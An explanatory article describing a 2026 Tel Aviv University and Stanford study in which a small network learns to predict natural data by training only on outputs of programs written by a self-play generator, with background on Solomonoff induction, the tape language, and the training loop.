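# Training an AI model only on data it generates itself: the Tel Aviv University and Stanford study of 2026

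## What the study did, and the background needed to follow it

In 2026 researchers at Tel Aviv University, Stanford University and elsewhere trained a small neural network that became better at predicting real text, images, sound, music, computer code and DNA without training on any of them. It trained only on numbers printed by short computer programs that a second neural network wrote. Both networks started from random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes), so neither had learned anything beforehand. The first network's prediction error on real data fell as the researchers spent more computing power on the process.

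The generator is the network that writes the programs, and the learner is the network that predicts their output. Natural data means data from the real world, such as web text, photographs, recordings or DNA, rather than sequences made by programs.

The result is about prediction, and the authors point out a limit. No amount of this training can teach a network the capital of Peru or the spelling of "Wednesday", because the output of an arbitrary program doesn't depend on either. The networks are also tiny. The largest has fewer than 25 million weights, less than a hundredth of the number in a 3-billion-weight language model, which is itself small by current standards.

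### The authors and the announcement

Cowsik, Dolev, Li, De Luca, Cohen, Goodman and Levine posted the study, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, as a preprint on 24 September 2026. The Israeli news site ynet ran the first press report on 2 November, under the headline *פריצת הדרך הישראלית שעשויה לשנות את עולם ה-AI* (roughly, "the Israeli breakthrough that could change the world of AI"). In it, Wullman (2026) described training without any outside data as a long-standing "holy grail" of the field and said the study demonstrated that it is feasible. Wullman also reported that Yoav Levine of Tel Aviv University's school of computer science supervised the work, which was part of Kfir Dolev's postdoctoral research there.

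The university issued a statement on Wednesday 4 November, and Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) summarised it the same day. Three days later, The Jerusalem Post published *Israeli researchers develop AI self teaching method without human-generated data*, a report by the news agency The Media Line. Both outlets reported the result and the caveat about facts.

### Why anyone would want to train this way

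Language models have improved largely because developers trained larger networks on more text. Good text is finite, and people have to collect, filter and mix it before it is of much use. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, which proposes a way to improve an existing language model without additional data, calls the need for ever more data a fundamental bottleneck. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, warns that good human-written questions and answers for such training are also scarce. It adds, more speculatively, that a system that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from tasks they write.

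A model that could produce its own useful training data would remove both limits. Its developers would still have to pay for computing, but they could turn more computing into more data as long as the data stayed useful. Keeping the data useful is the hard part. A computer can generate endless bytes at almost no cost, but nearly all of them are worthless for training.

The researchers also had a scientific reason for starting with random weights, though they do not recommend this as the practical way to build a model. If a network never trained on natural data gets better at predicting it, the improvement must have come from the exercises it generated itself. That effect would be harder to isolate in a network that had already been trained on web text.

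### Predicting the next byte

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase in making a language model. Developers train a network to predict what comes next at every position in a very large body of text. Most language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the learner in this study predicts bytes.

A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, and every computer file is a string of them. The word "cat" is 99, 97, 116. A colour photograph becomes three bytes per pixel, for red, green and blue. A sound recording becomes a list of the wave's heights at successive instants. For DNA, the authors use the numbers 0 to 7, because their source file distinguishes between capital and small A, C, G and T. Since all these kinds of data are in the same form, the authors could measure one network's predictions on each of them without altering it.

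At each position, the learner takes the preceding bytes as input and returns 256 probabilities, one for each possible value of the next byte. The training procedure computes the direction in which to shift all the weights so that the byte that actually came next would have received a higher probability, then moves the weights a small step in that direction. Each step is called an update, and training consists of a great many updates.

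The standard measure of error is cross-entropy. If the network gave probability *p* to the byte that actually came next, the cost of that byte is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a probability of 1/256 costs 8 bits. The average over a whole sequence of *T* bytes is the error in bits per byte:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

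Suppose a sequence has four bytes, and the network assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/256 to the correct values. The losses are 1, 1, 2 and 8 bits, which average 3 bits per byte. The one bad guess accounts for two thirds of the 12-bit total.

The unit's name comes from data compression. A compression program that uses the network's probabilities can store a file in almost exactly the number of bits the formula gives, so better predictions produce smaller files. A network with an error of 3 bits per byte could shrink a file to about three eighths of its size.

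A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 possible byte values scores 8 bits per byte on any file. A score above 8 means the network made confident predictions that were wrong. For example, it scores 12 bits on a byte if it gave the correct value a probability of 1/4096. On truly random bytes, no prediction method can average below 8 bits per byte.

Someone who knows only that the DNA file contains eight different values, and treats them as equally likely, scores 3 bits per byte, because log₂ 8 = 3. A network with no training on DNA could get much of the way from 8 bits per byte to 3 just by assigning lower probability, as it processes the sequence, to values that haven't appeared. This requires no knowledge of biology, only a general ability to adjust predictions to the current sequence, which a network could in principle learn from sequences of any origin. The study's main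 experiments track zero-shot loss, which is the learner's error on natural data on which it has not been trained.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

At every position, the learner's correct answer is the byte that the program printed. The generator has no correct answer to learn from, because nobody knows which program it should write. The researchers therefore train it by reinforcement learning, in which a network produces something, receives a score for it (the reward), and has its weights adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One score for a whole program gives far less information than a correct answer for every byte, so the generator's training depends heavily on what the score measures.

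In self-play, the source of the exercises improves along with the network that trains on them. The best-known case comes from the board game Go. DeepMind trained its first AlphaGo system partly on records of games between strong human players, and in 2016 that system beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random weights and the rules of Go, played against itself, and learned from the outcomes, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI's account of its own work with the method, reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 three days after self-play began.

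Go has fixed rules, which generate every possible game, and a winner. Pretraining lacks both, so the researchers needed a substitute for each to use self-play there. They replaced the rules with a programming language, so that the "moves" are programs and their output is the training material. They replaced winning with a measure of how useful a program's output is to the learner at its current stage.

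The generator is rewarded for producing data that is useful to the learner, and difficulty matters only so far as it serves that, so the two networks are not opponents like two Go players. A generator trained to defeat the learner would output random bytes, which are as hard to predict as anything can be when averaged over many sequences, but the learner could learn nothing from them. The Jerusalem Post's description of "increasingly difficult exercises" is therefore only half right.

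Other researchers had already applied self-play to language models, but mostly to ones that had been through ordinary pretraining. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, for instance, reports experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on a huge body of text. "Data-free" in that title refers to the additional training, whereas in the Tel Aviv and Stanford study it covers all training from the first weight update.

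### Predicting by weighing all programs

The choice of computer programs as training material goes back to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theory uses the idea of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer made up of a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and changes one cell at a time and moves left or right, and a finite list of rules for what the head does. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. Any sequence that a computer can produce is therefore the output of some program for a universal machine. Ordinary programming languages are universal in the same sense, except that real computers have limited memory.

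Solomonoff asked how to predict the continuation of a sequence without knowing where it comes from. His method considers every program whose output begins with the part observed so far, and treats the rest of each program's output as a prediction. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves its influence.

The sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 could come from a program that repeats "1, 2" forever, or from a more complicated one that prints the same six numbers and then sevens forever. If the first program takes 10 bits and the second takes 16, the first gets 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the second. If they were the only two candidates, the next number would be 1 with a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%. Solomonoff's method does the same with all programs at once. It formalizes the old advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, while still giving some weight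 to more complicated explanations in case the simplest one fails.

If a program of ℓ bits generates a sequence, Solomonoff's method predicts the sequence with a total loss of at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence is. To see why, let *M(x)* be the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with the sequence *x*. With a suitable way of coding programs, all the weights add up to at most 1, and the probability that the method assigns to the whole of *x*, byte after byte, is at least *M(x)*. If an ℓ-bit program generates *x*, it contributes 2^(−ℓ) to *M(x)*, so this probability is at least 2^(−ℓ). The total loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so it is at most ℓ bits. For example, if an 80-bit program prints a thousand bytes, the method's total loss is at most 80 bits, or 0.08 bits per byte, while treating all byte values as equally likely would give a loss of 8,000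 bits. A similar bound holds for sources that involve chance.

Nobody can carry out this method. Finding the weights requires knowing which programs print the observed sequence, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For the same reason, no general procedure can determine whether a silent program will eventually print the next byte. Running more programs for longer raises the estimated weights toward the correct ones, but there is no way to know how far off they still are. A time limit on each program removes this obstacle, but there are still too many programs to run, since the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length and exceeds 10³⁰ at 100 bits.

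A neural network can approximate Solomonoff's method with a practical amount of computation. Researchers can run a large sample of programs in advance and train the network on the output, so that its weights capture recurring patterns and it doesn't have to search through programs for each prediction. The obvious way to choose the sample, following Solomonoff's weighting, is to build each program by picking instructions at random until the "end of program" symbol comes up. In a language with *k* symbols, each additional instruction divides a program's probability by *k*. The result is the universal prior, a fixed distribution over all programs that favours short ones.

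The universal prior covers every program, but it takes no account of what the network has already learned. It is just as likely to produce a trivial loop after the network has mastered trivial loops as before. The authors propose keeping the same space of programs but replacing the fixed distribution with an adaptive one, the generator. Their main baseline is sampling from the universal prior, which shows how much the network would learn from the programs alone, without self-play.

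### The whole loop in brief

In each round of training, the generator writes a batch of short programs in the tape language, a minimal programming language modelled on a Turing machine. The round's program pool combines these with slightly altered copies of earlier successful programs and some older programs that are reused. A simulated machine runs every program in the pool, each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict those bytes. A program receives a higher reward the more closely the update its output would cause matches the direction in which the learner's weights have been moving. Reinforcement learning then shifts the generator towards programs that receive higher rewards. The researchers use natural data only to measure the learner's error, and they do not use that measurement to update either network.

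## Choosing the space of possible data: programs for a tiny computer

The generator starts with random weights, so its first programs are nearly random strings of symbols. In most programming languages, such strings would give the learner almost nothing to train on. A random string of characters is almost never a valid Python program, for example, and an invalid program prints nothing. Cowsik and colleagues needed a language that can express any computation, but in which random strings still run and sometimes do something interesting. They based theirs on Brainfuck, an extremely minimal language that Urban Müller, a Swiss student, created in 1993.

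### Eight instructions and a row of cells

A program in the tape language works on a row of cells. Each cell holds one byte and starts at 0, and a head rests on one cell at a time. The instructions `>` and `<` move the head one cell to the right or left. `+` adds 1 to the cell under the head, and `-` subtracts 1. `.` prints the cell's value, and `,` replaces the value with a byte from an input tape.

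The last two instructions, `[` and `]`, make a loop. When the machine reaches `[`, it checks the cell under the head. If the value is 0, it skips past the matching `]`. Otherwise it runs the instructions between the brackets, returns to `[` and checks again.

For example, `+++[>+.<-]` prints 1, 2, 3. The three plus signs set the first cell to 3. On each pass through the loop, the head moves right, adds 1 to the second cell, prints it, moves back and subtracts 1 from the first cell. After three passes the first cell holds 0 and the loop ends.

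These eight instructions can express any computation, given an unlimited tape and unlimited time. Most useful programs are very long and nearly unreadable, but that matters little here because no person has to write them and the learner trains only on their output.

The input tape holds random bytes, with all 256 values equally likely. A program that contains `,` can therefore print something different each time it runs, so one short program can represent a family of sequences. The same instruction also lets very short programs print noise. The five-symbol program `+[,.]` prints random bytes until one of them is 0, which takes 256 bytes on average.

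### Why every program runs

In ordinary Brainfuck, a program can fail because it has an unmatched bracket or moves the head off the end of the tape. Cowsik and colleagues' machine avoids both failures. It ignores unmatched brackets, and its tape is a ring, so a head that leaves one end comes back at the other. Cell values also wrap, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0 and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255.

A program can also run forever, so the machine limits the number of steps. It stops when it reaches that limit, when it reaches the end of the program, or when the program has printed the required number of bytes. If the output is too short, zeros fill the rest. Every string of instructions therefore produces a sequence of the same length.

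The limits cut off any program that needs more tape or more steps, but any practical version of Solomonoff's method would need such limits too.

### Ten shortcuts

Brainfuck programmers often use certain combinations of instructions, such as the three symbols that clear a cell. The researchers added ten single-character instructions for such patterns because these seemed to make self-play more efficient in preliminary experiments. The original eight instructions can already do everything the new ones do.

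| Shortcut | Written out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `Z` | `[-]` | Sets the cell to 0 |
| `R` | `[->+<]` | Adds the cell's value to the cell on its right, then leaves 0 behind |
| `L` | `[->+++<]` | Adds three times the value to the cell on its right, leaving 0 |
| `N` | `[-<->]` | Subtracts the value from the cell on its left, leaving 0 |
| `C` | `[->+>+<<]` | Adds the value to each of the next two cells on the right, leaving 0 |
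| `G` | `[>]` | Moves the head right to the nearest cell that holds 0 |
| `H` | `[<]` | Moves the head left to the nearest cell that holds 0 |
| `W` | `[[-]>+<]` | If the value isn't 0, sets it to 0 and adds 1 to the cell on its right |
| `V` | `[.>]` | Prints one cell after another until it reaches a 0 |
| `X` | `[-]` and sixteen `+` | Sets the cell to 16 |

The generator thus chooses among 19 symbols: eight instructions, ten shortcuts and an end-of-program symbol. Its untrained choices are close to uniform, so the number of symbols affects which programs it is likely to produce early. The program `+[.L>]`, which the next part traces, takes seven draws, six for its instructions and one for the end symbol. A uniform sampler produces it once in 19⁷, or about 894 million, attempts. Without shortcuts, the same program is `+[.[->+++<]>]`, which takes 14 draws from nine symbols. A uniform sampler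 produces that version once in about 23 trillion attempts, so the shortcut makes the program about 25,000 times more likely.

Adding shortcuts makes programs that don't use them rarer, because the sampler has more symbols to choose from. A uniform sampler finds `+[.++]` once in 4.8 million (9⁷) attempts with the small alphabet and once in 894 million with the large one. In choosing the shortcuts, the researchers were therefore guessing which operations would prove useful. All the methods they compare use the same 19 symbols, so the shortcuts alone can't explain an advantage of self-play over uniform sampling.

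Even with the shortcuts, most random programs are dull. About a third contain no print instruction, because the end symbol is as likely to come up first as either of the two print instructions, `.` and `V`.

### Three programs from the self-play runs

Cowsik and colleagues searched the programs saved during their self-play runs for outputs that follow familiar mathematical rules. Three of the programs they found are short enough to trace by hand.

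The program `+[.++]` prints the odd numbers. The first `+` sets the cell to 1. The loop repeats as long as the cell isn't 0, and each pass prints the value and then adds 2. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 255, after which the value wraps to 1 and the sequence starts over. Adding 2 to an odd number never gives 0, even with wrapping, so the loop can't end by itself.

`+[.L>]` prints powers of 3. It also begins by setting a cell to 1 and printing it. `L` then adds three times that value to the next cell, changing it from 0 to 3, and `>` moves the head there. The next pass prints 3 and puts 9 in the following cell. The output continues with 27, 81 and 243. The next power, 729, is too large for a byte, so the machine prints the remainder after division by 256, which is 217. The sequence repeats after 64 numbers. A program that doubled instead would print only zeros after 128, because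 256 wraps to 0.

The program `,[[.C>.C>]` prints Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The `,` puts a random byte in the first cell. The closing bracket pairs with the nearer opening bracket, and the machine ignores the other one. Inside the loop, `.C>` appears twice. Each time, it prints the current cell, adds its value to the next two cells and moves one cell to the right.

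| Printed | Next cell afterwards | Cell after that |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *a* | 2*a* | *a* |
| 2*a* | 3*a* | 2*a* |
| 3*a* | 5*a* | 3*a* |
| 5*a* | 8*a* | 5*a* |

Each cell receives one contribution from each of the two cells before it, so copying alone produces the addition rule. When *a* is 1, the output is the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. When *a* is 7, it is 7, 7, 14, 21, 35. When *a* is 0, the machine skips the loop and prints nothing.

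The repeated `.C>` keeps the program from stopping. The 192nd Fibonacci number is the first one divisible by 256, so this machine stores it as 0. With a single `.C>` and *a* equal to 1, the loop would find that 0 and end after 191 numbers. With two, the machine checks only every other number, and none of the numbers it checks is 0.

Because the first byte is random, the learner can't do well by memorising one output of this program. It needs to learn something like the rule, which is to add the last two bytes, wrapping at 256. The program also relies heavily on its shortcuts. `C` does the copying, as `L` does the tripling in the program for powers of 3.

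### How rare such programs are

The researchers looked for five families of sequences. In an arithmetic sequence, the difference between neighbouring numbers is constant. In a quadratic sequence, the second differences (the differences between those differences) are constant, and in a cubic sequence, the third differences are constant. In a geometric sequence, each number is a fixed whole-number multiple of the previous one. In a Fibonacci-like sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two, starting from any two values. All the arithmetic is modulo 256.

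An output could begin with up to 30 unrelated bytes, but everything after them had to obey the rule. The researchers also excluded sequences that repeated after fewer than 30 numbers, such as those that settle on a constant and short cycles like 0, 16, 32 and so on, which returns to its start after 16 numbers.

For comparison, the researchers drew 164 million programs uniformly, that is, from the universal prior. Of these, 1,526 printed an arithmetic sequence, and none printed a sequence from the other four families. These counts include any program with the right kind of output. The exact program `+[.++]` would appear only 0.18 times on average in a sample of this size, so nearly all of the 1,526 must have been other programs.

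To compare this with self-play, Cowsik and colleagues converted the counts to rounds of 1,024 new programs each. The arithmetic family appeared about once in every 107,500 programs (164,000,000 / 1,526), or about once every 105 rounds.

The other four families need a different calculation, since there are no hits to divide by. If a program type has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, *p* is at most 3/*n*:

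$$p \le \frac{3}{1.64\times 10^{8}} \approx 1.8\times 10^{-8}, \qquad \frac{1}{1024\,p} \ge 53{,}000 \text{ rounds}$$

The sample is as large as 160,000 rounds of new programs. The 53,000 figure is a third of that because it is a cautious lower bound on the expected wait. It is the same for all four families, so readers can't tell from it which is the rarest.

| Family | Earliest saved round in self-play | Expected first round with uniform sampling |
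|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | about 105 |
| Geometric | 256 | more than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci-like | 512 | more than 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 512 | more than 53,000 |
| Cubic | 512 | more than 53,000 |

A wait of 53,000 rounds is longer than any run in the study. The largest training budget was 34.36 billion bytes, or about 8,200 rounds of 1,024 sequences at 4,096 bytes each. Uniform sampling would probably not produce a Fibonacci program in a run of that length.

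The two columns of the table don't measure quite the same thing, though. The self-play column gives the earliest find in any of several runs, which tends to come sooner the more runs there are, while the other column gives the expectation for one run. For example, the self-play column lists an arithmetic sequence at round 0, before the generator has had any training, so self-play can't explain that find. A batch of 1,024 uniform programs has just under a 1% chance of containing an arithmetic sequence, so the find points either to luck across many runs or to accidental differences between an untrained generator and a uniform sampler.

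Luck is not a plausible explanation for the other families. The researchers saved programs only once every 256 rounds, so by round 512 each run had three saved batches, or about 3,000 programs. Even a hundred runs would have produced only about 300,000 saved programs. At the highest rate compatible with the uniform sample, these would include an average of about 0.006 Fibonacci programs. Saving so rarely can also make self-play look slower than it was, since a run may have found such a program up to 255 rounds before the first saved batch that contains it.

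So the generator learned to write programs that uniform sampling almost never produces. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from adapting to the learner, because any sampler that favours livelier programs would beat uniform sampling, even if it never changed, and earlier researchers had already built such a sampler.

### Earlier work: programs and networks drawn at random

The tape language closely follows one from Google DeepMind. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs to see whether the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff's method. Their Brainfuck variant dropped the instruction that reads input, leaving seven, and its cells could hold 17 values instead of 256. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps on 200 cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Training took 500,000 updates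 of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences.

Larger networks predicted the outputs better. The researchers judged the predictions against the bound described in the previous section, under which the total loss on a sequence should be no greater than the length in bits of the program that prints it. In a language with seven instructions, each instruction takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, so the bound for a ten-instruction program is about 28 bits. The networks' average loss was below this bound, even though they never saw the programs. The bound is loose, however, because many different programs can print the same sequence.

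Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on other problems. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The experiments showed that practice on random programs carries over to other computed sequences, but they didn't involve text, images or any other natural data.

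Uniform sampling was wasteful here too, because only about one program in 5,000 printed anything other than a very regular pattern. The team collected the more interesting programs and fitted a simple statistical model to them that chose each instruction based on the previous two. Sampling from this model raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%. The improved sampler was still fixed, and the team had not yet retrained the networks on its programs when they published.

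They also proved that such a sampler can remain universal. Under mild conditions, it may favour some programs as strongly as it likes, provided it gives every program some probability. The reason is easy to see from the loss bound. If a predictor weighs programs by the probabilities *Q* of the sampler, its total loss on the output of a program *q* is at most

$$-\log_2 Q(q)\ \text{bits}$$

The bound is about 10 bits for a program that the sampler draws once in a thousand times, and about 40 bits for one that it draws once in a trillion times. Making useful programs more likely lowers the bound for them and raises it for the rest. This is the theoretical case for a generator that learns. A neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next symbol never completely rules out a program, but it can make some so unlikely that they never appear in practice.

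Peter Bloem of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam extended the approach to real data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the programs with small, untrained neural networks with random weights. Each was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. Such a network turns random characters into a partly predictable sequence. Bloem then passed many of these outputs through more random networks, so the data reflected several rounds of computation.

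An extra pass can't remove any kind of sequence from the mix, as long as there is some chance of drawing a network that simply copies its input. If that chance is *c*, and *mₙ(x)* is the probability of getting the sequence *x* after *n* passes, then

$$m_{n+1}(x) \ge c\, m_n(x)$$

The guarantee weakens with each pass, because the factor *c* applies every time. In the experiments, the repeated passes did help.

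Bloem trained transformers of four sizes on about 20 million such sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and program code. He compared them with a Markov model, which predicts the next character by counting what followed the same few characters earlier in the passage. The transformers did substantially better on the real text and code, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. On most of the artificial test sequences, the transformers did not beat the Markov model.

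Bloem also continued training one of the models on Wikipedia or on Linux source code. The model reached its best performance about a million sequences sooner than the same network starting from random weights, not counting the 20 million artificial sequences it had already trained on.

Researchers therefore knew before 2026 that a network trained without natural data could predict natural text far better than chance, and that larger networks did better. Cowsik and colleagues mainly add a generator that changes with the learner, whereas Bloem's source of data stayed the same throughout training. They also extend the tests to images, sound, music and DNA, and measure how the error falls as computing power grows. Bloem had compared a few model sizes and raised the possibility of a scaling law.

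Their experiments compare self-play with uniformly sampled programs and random grammars, but not with Bloem's random networks. Bloem found that random networks gave better results than the DeepMind team's program machine with its limits on time, memory and program length raised by factors of up to 250. Bloem suggests this may be because graphics processors run neural networks efficiently, which allows more computation in the same time, or because random networks happen to produce patterns closer to those of text. Uniformly sampled programs are therefore not the strongest fixed source of data that self-play could have been compared with.

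## Running one round of training, step by step

Self-play replaces such fixed sources with a mix of programs that changes every round. A round has five steps: build the program pool, run the programs, update the learner on their output, score the programs, and use the scores to update the generator.

### The two networks

The generator and the learner are separate transformers with the same design, which follows Meta's Llama models. A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers, in which each position combines information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Both networks have a vocabulary of 256 symbols, one per byte value. The learner needs all of them, but the generator needs only the 19 that represent the symbols of the tape language.

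To write a program, the generator draws a symbol from its own probabilities, appends it and repeats this until it draws the end-of-program symbol. Its probability of writing a whole program *x* is therefore the product of the probabilities of the individual symbols:

$$g(x) = \prod_{t} g(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Information about the learner reaches the generator only through the rewards.

### Building the program pool

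The pool for each round contains 1,024 new programs, plus programs replayed from previous rounds. The generator writes some of the new programs from scratch, and the others are mutants, which differ by one symbol from a program that earned a reward earlier. The first round has nothing to mutate or replay, so its pool consists entirely of the generator's nearly random programs.

Mutation is used because small edits to a good program may produce better ones that the generator would be unlikely to write. Each mutation replaces, inserts or deletes a single symbol. One such edit can turn `+[.++]`, which prints the odd numbers, into any of 227 different programs. One of them is `,[.++]`, which counts up in twos from a random byte. A uniform sampler writes that program once in 894 million attempts, while a sampler that picked evenly among the 227 programs would find it once in 227.

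A single edit can't reach every program. The program for powers of 3, `+[.L>]`, is two edits from `+[.++]`, and both intermediate programs are dull. `+[.+>]` prints a single 1 and stops, while `+[.L+]` prints 1 forever. Mutation would find `+[.L>]` by this route only if one of these two programs survived long enough to be mutated itself.

If the researchers always mutated the programs with the highest rewards, they could end up with only variations on one kind of program. To prevent this, they use an archive based on MAP-Elites, a search method from robotics and evolutionary computing. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed it because search algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions. Their method divides possible solutions into cells according to features the user chooses, such as a robot's height and weight, and keeps the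 best solution found in each cell. It then picks a cell at random, alters the solution there, and places the result in the cell that matches its features if it is better than the solution already there.

Cowsik and colleagues sort programs by two features. The first is how deeply the loops are nested when the program runs, from 0 to 8, with anything deeper counted as 8. The second is the program's length, in four ranges divided at 8, 16 and 32 symbols. This gives 9 × 4 = 36 cells, or niches. Each niche holds up to eight programs instead of one, so the archive has room for 288.

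When the researchers choose a program to mutate, they give every occupied niche the same chance of supplying it. A niche with one deeply nested program is therefore as likely to supply it as a niche with eight simple ones. If they drew evenly from all archived programs, the niche with eight would be eight times as likely.

A program's reward depends on what the learner needed when the program was scored, and those needs soon change. The researchers therefore multiply every stored reward by 0.97 each round. A stored reward loses half its value in about 23 rounds and 95% in about 100, so a newer program can displace an old one that once scored far higher. But the decay helps remove outdated programs only where newer ones compete with them. Because a reward never decays to zero, an outdated program in a niche that few programs enter can stay for a long time and keep producing mutants.

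The archive also admits only programs with a positive reward. This rule excludes almost nothing, because the reward is an absolute value and is hardly ever exactly zero. Competition for eight places keeps poor programs out, but it is weak in the emptier niches. Weak competition may sometimes be useful, since a dull program such as `+[.L+]` can be a step towards a good one.

Replay is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in neural networks in which training on new material overwrites what they learned earlier. A generator that keeps moving to new kinds of programs could cause this in the learner. The researchers therefore keep a bank of all the programs that entered earlier rounds as new programs or mutants, and draw some from it each round. Each replayed program runs again with new random input.

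Unlike the archive, the bank gives every program the same chance of being replayed, whatever its reward. About half of the programs replayed in round 1,000 therefore come from the first 500 rounds, and about a tenth from the first 100, when the generator had little training. Some of them are bound to have been of little use even when they were new.

There is some evidence from a related setting that replay helps. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a self-play method for a pretrained language model with 4 billion weights, in which one part of the system writes mathematics problems and is discouraged from writing ones similar to those it wrote before. The model's average score on mathematics tests was 52.59 with replay and 51.18 without it. The paper attributes the lower score to more forgetting. That is consistent with the result, but a lower final score doesn't by itself show that the model forgot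 anything.

### Running the programs and updating the learner

The simulated machine takes a sequence of 4,096 bytes from each program in the pool, so the new programs alone supply about 4.2 million bytes a round.

The learner's objective is the ordinary one from pretraining. For a pool of *n* sequences *y*₁ to *yₙ*, it is the average prediction error:

$$L_{\text{learner}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i;\theta)$$

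Here θ stands for the learner's weights, and *L(yᵢ; θ)* is its error on one sequence. The formula does not depend on the rewards, so a useless program counts as much as a useful one in this step. The rewards affect the learner only later, by changing which programs appear in the pool.

This average is a poor measure of progress. The error on a program that prints pure noise stays at about 8 bits per byte however good the learner becomes. The average can also rise while the learner improves, if the generator moves on to harder programs. Measuring the error on natural data avoids this because the test data stays the same.

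### Scoring the programs and updating the generator

Each program now gets its reward for matching the learner's direction of change, and the generator's objective turns these rewards into changes in the generator's weights. In outline, training minimises

$$L_{\text{generator}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i A_i \;+\; \beta\, D(g,u) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i w_i \log g(x_i)$$

The first term makes programs with above-average rewards more likely, the second keeps the generator close to uniform sampling, and the third trains it to imitate rewarded programs. The constants β and λ set the strength of the last two terms.

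**The normalised score.** *Aᵢ* is the program's reward compared with the rest of the pool:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a pool has five programs with rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 64, which average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. The first four programs each score (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, and the fifth scores (11 − 3)/4 = 2. The update makes the fifth program more likely and the other four less likely, even though all five rewards are positive.

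Normalisation keeps the generator's updates at a steady size, even though the raw rewards depend on how far the learner has been moving, which varies during training. The drawback is that when all the programs in a pool are about equally useful, normalisation magnifies differences that hardly matter. For example, rewards of 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.11 give the same scores as rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1.

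Researchers who train language models to reason use the same calculation. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies it to several answers to one question. The generator has no question to answer, so the comparison group is the whole pool.

**The correction for replayed programs.** The standard theory of this kind of reinforcement learning assumes that the current network produced the samples. But an earlier version of the generator wrote the replayed programs, and the current version may rarely write programs that the earlier one wrote often. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this can mislead training. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an older policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58.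 Uncorrected training pushes each action up by its share of the sample times its distance above the average, which is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second action but only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the third. Training that keeps using this sample settles on the second action, even though the third has a higher reward, because the second is more common in the data.

The remedy is importance sampling, which weights each sample by how much more or less likely it has become:

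$$\rho(x) = \frac{g_{\text{now}}(x)}{g_{\text{then}}(x)}$$

A program whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts 100 times as much, and one whose probability has fallen by the same factor counts one hundredth as much. Programs that the generator has become much less likely to produce therefore barely affect this term, although the learner still trains on their output in full.

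These ratios can become extreme because each is a product over all the symbols in a program, and a single huge ratio could outweigh the rest of the pool. Cowsik and colleagues clip the ratio, but only below e⁻²⁰ (about 1 in 485 million) and above e²⁰ (about 485 million). If the probability of a program with six instructions and an end symbol rose from that of a uniform draw to certainty, the ratio would be 19⁷, or 894 million, which is less than twice the upper limit. The limit therefore almost never applies to short programs. It probably serves more to prevent numerical overflow than to restrain the updates.

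Zheng and colleagues, whose work the study cites for its ratio, set much tighter limits. They take the *n*th root of the ratio for a sequence of *n* symbols to get a per-symbol average, then clip it at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Such tight limits make sense for samples only a few updates old. They would be impractical for programs written thousands of rounds earlier, so replay requires looser limits, though not necessarily as loose as the study's.

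Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that the clipping matters more than the correction. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using samples from older versions of the model. Training collapsed without clipping, but with it, training went almost equally well whether or not they used the ratio. They could also widen the clipping limits considerably without losing stability, except when all the data came from the initial model. If the same holds for the generator, its stability must come mainly from the other two terms.

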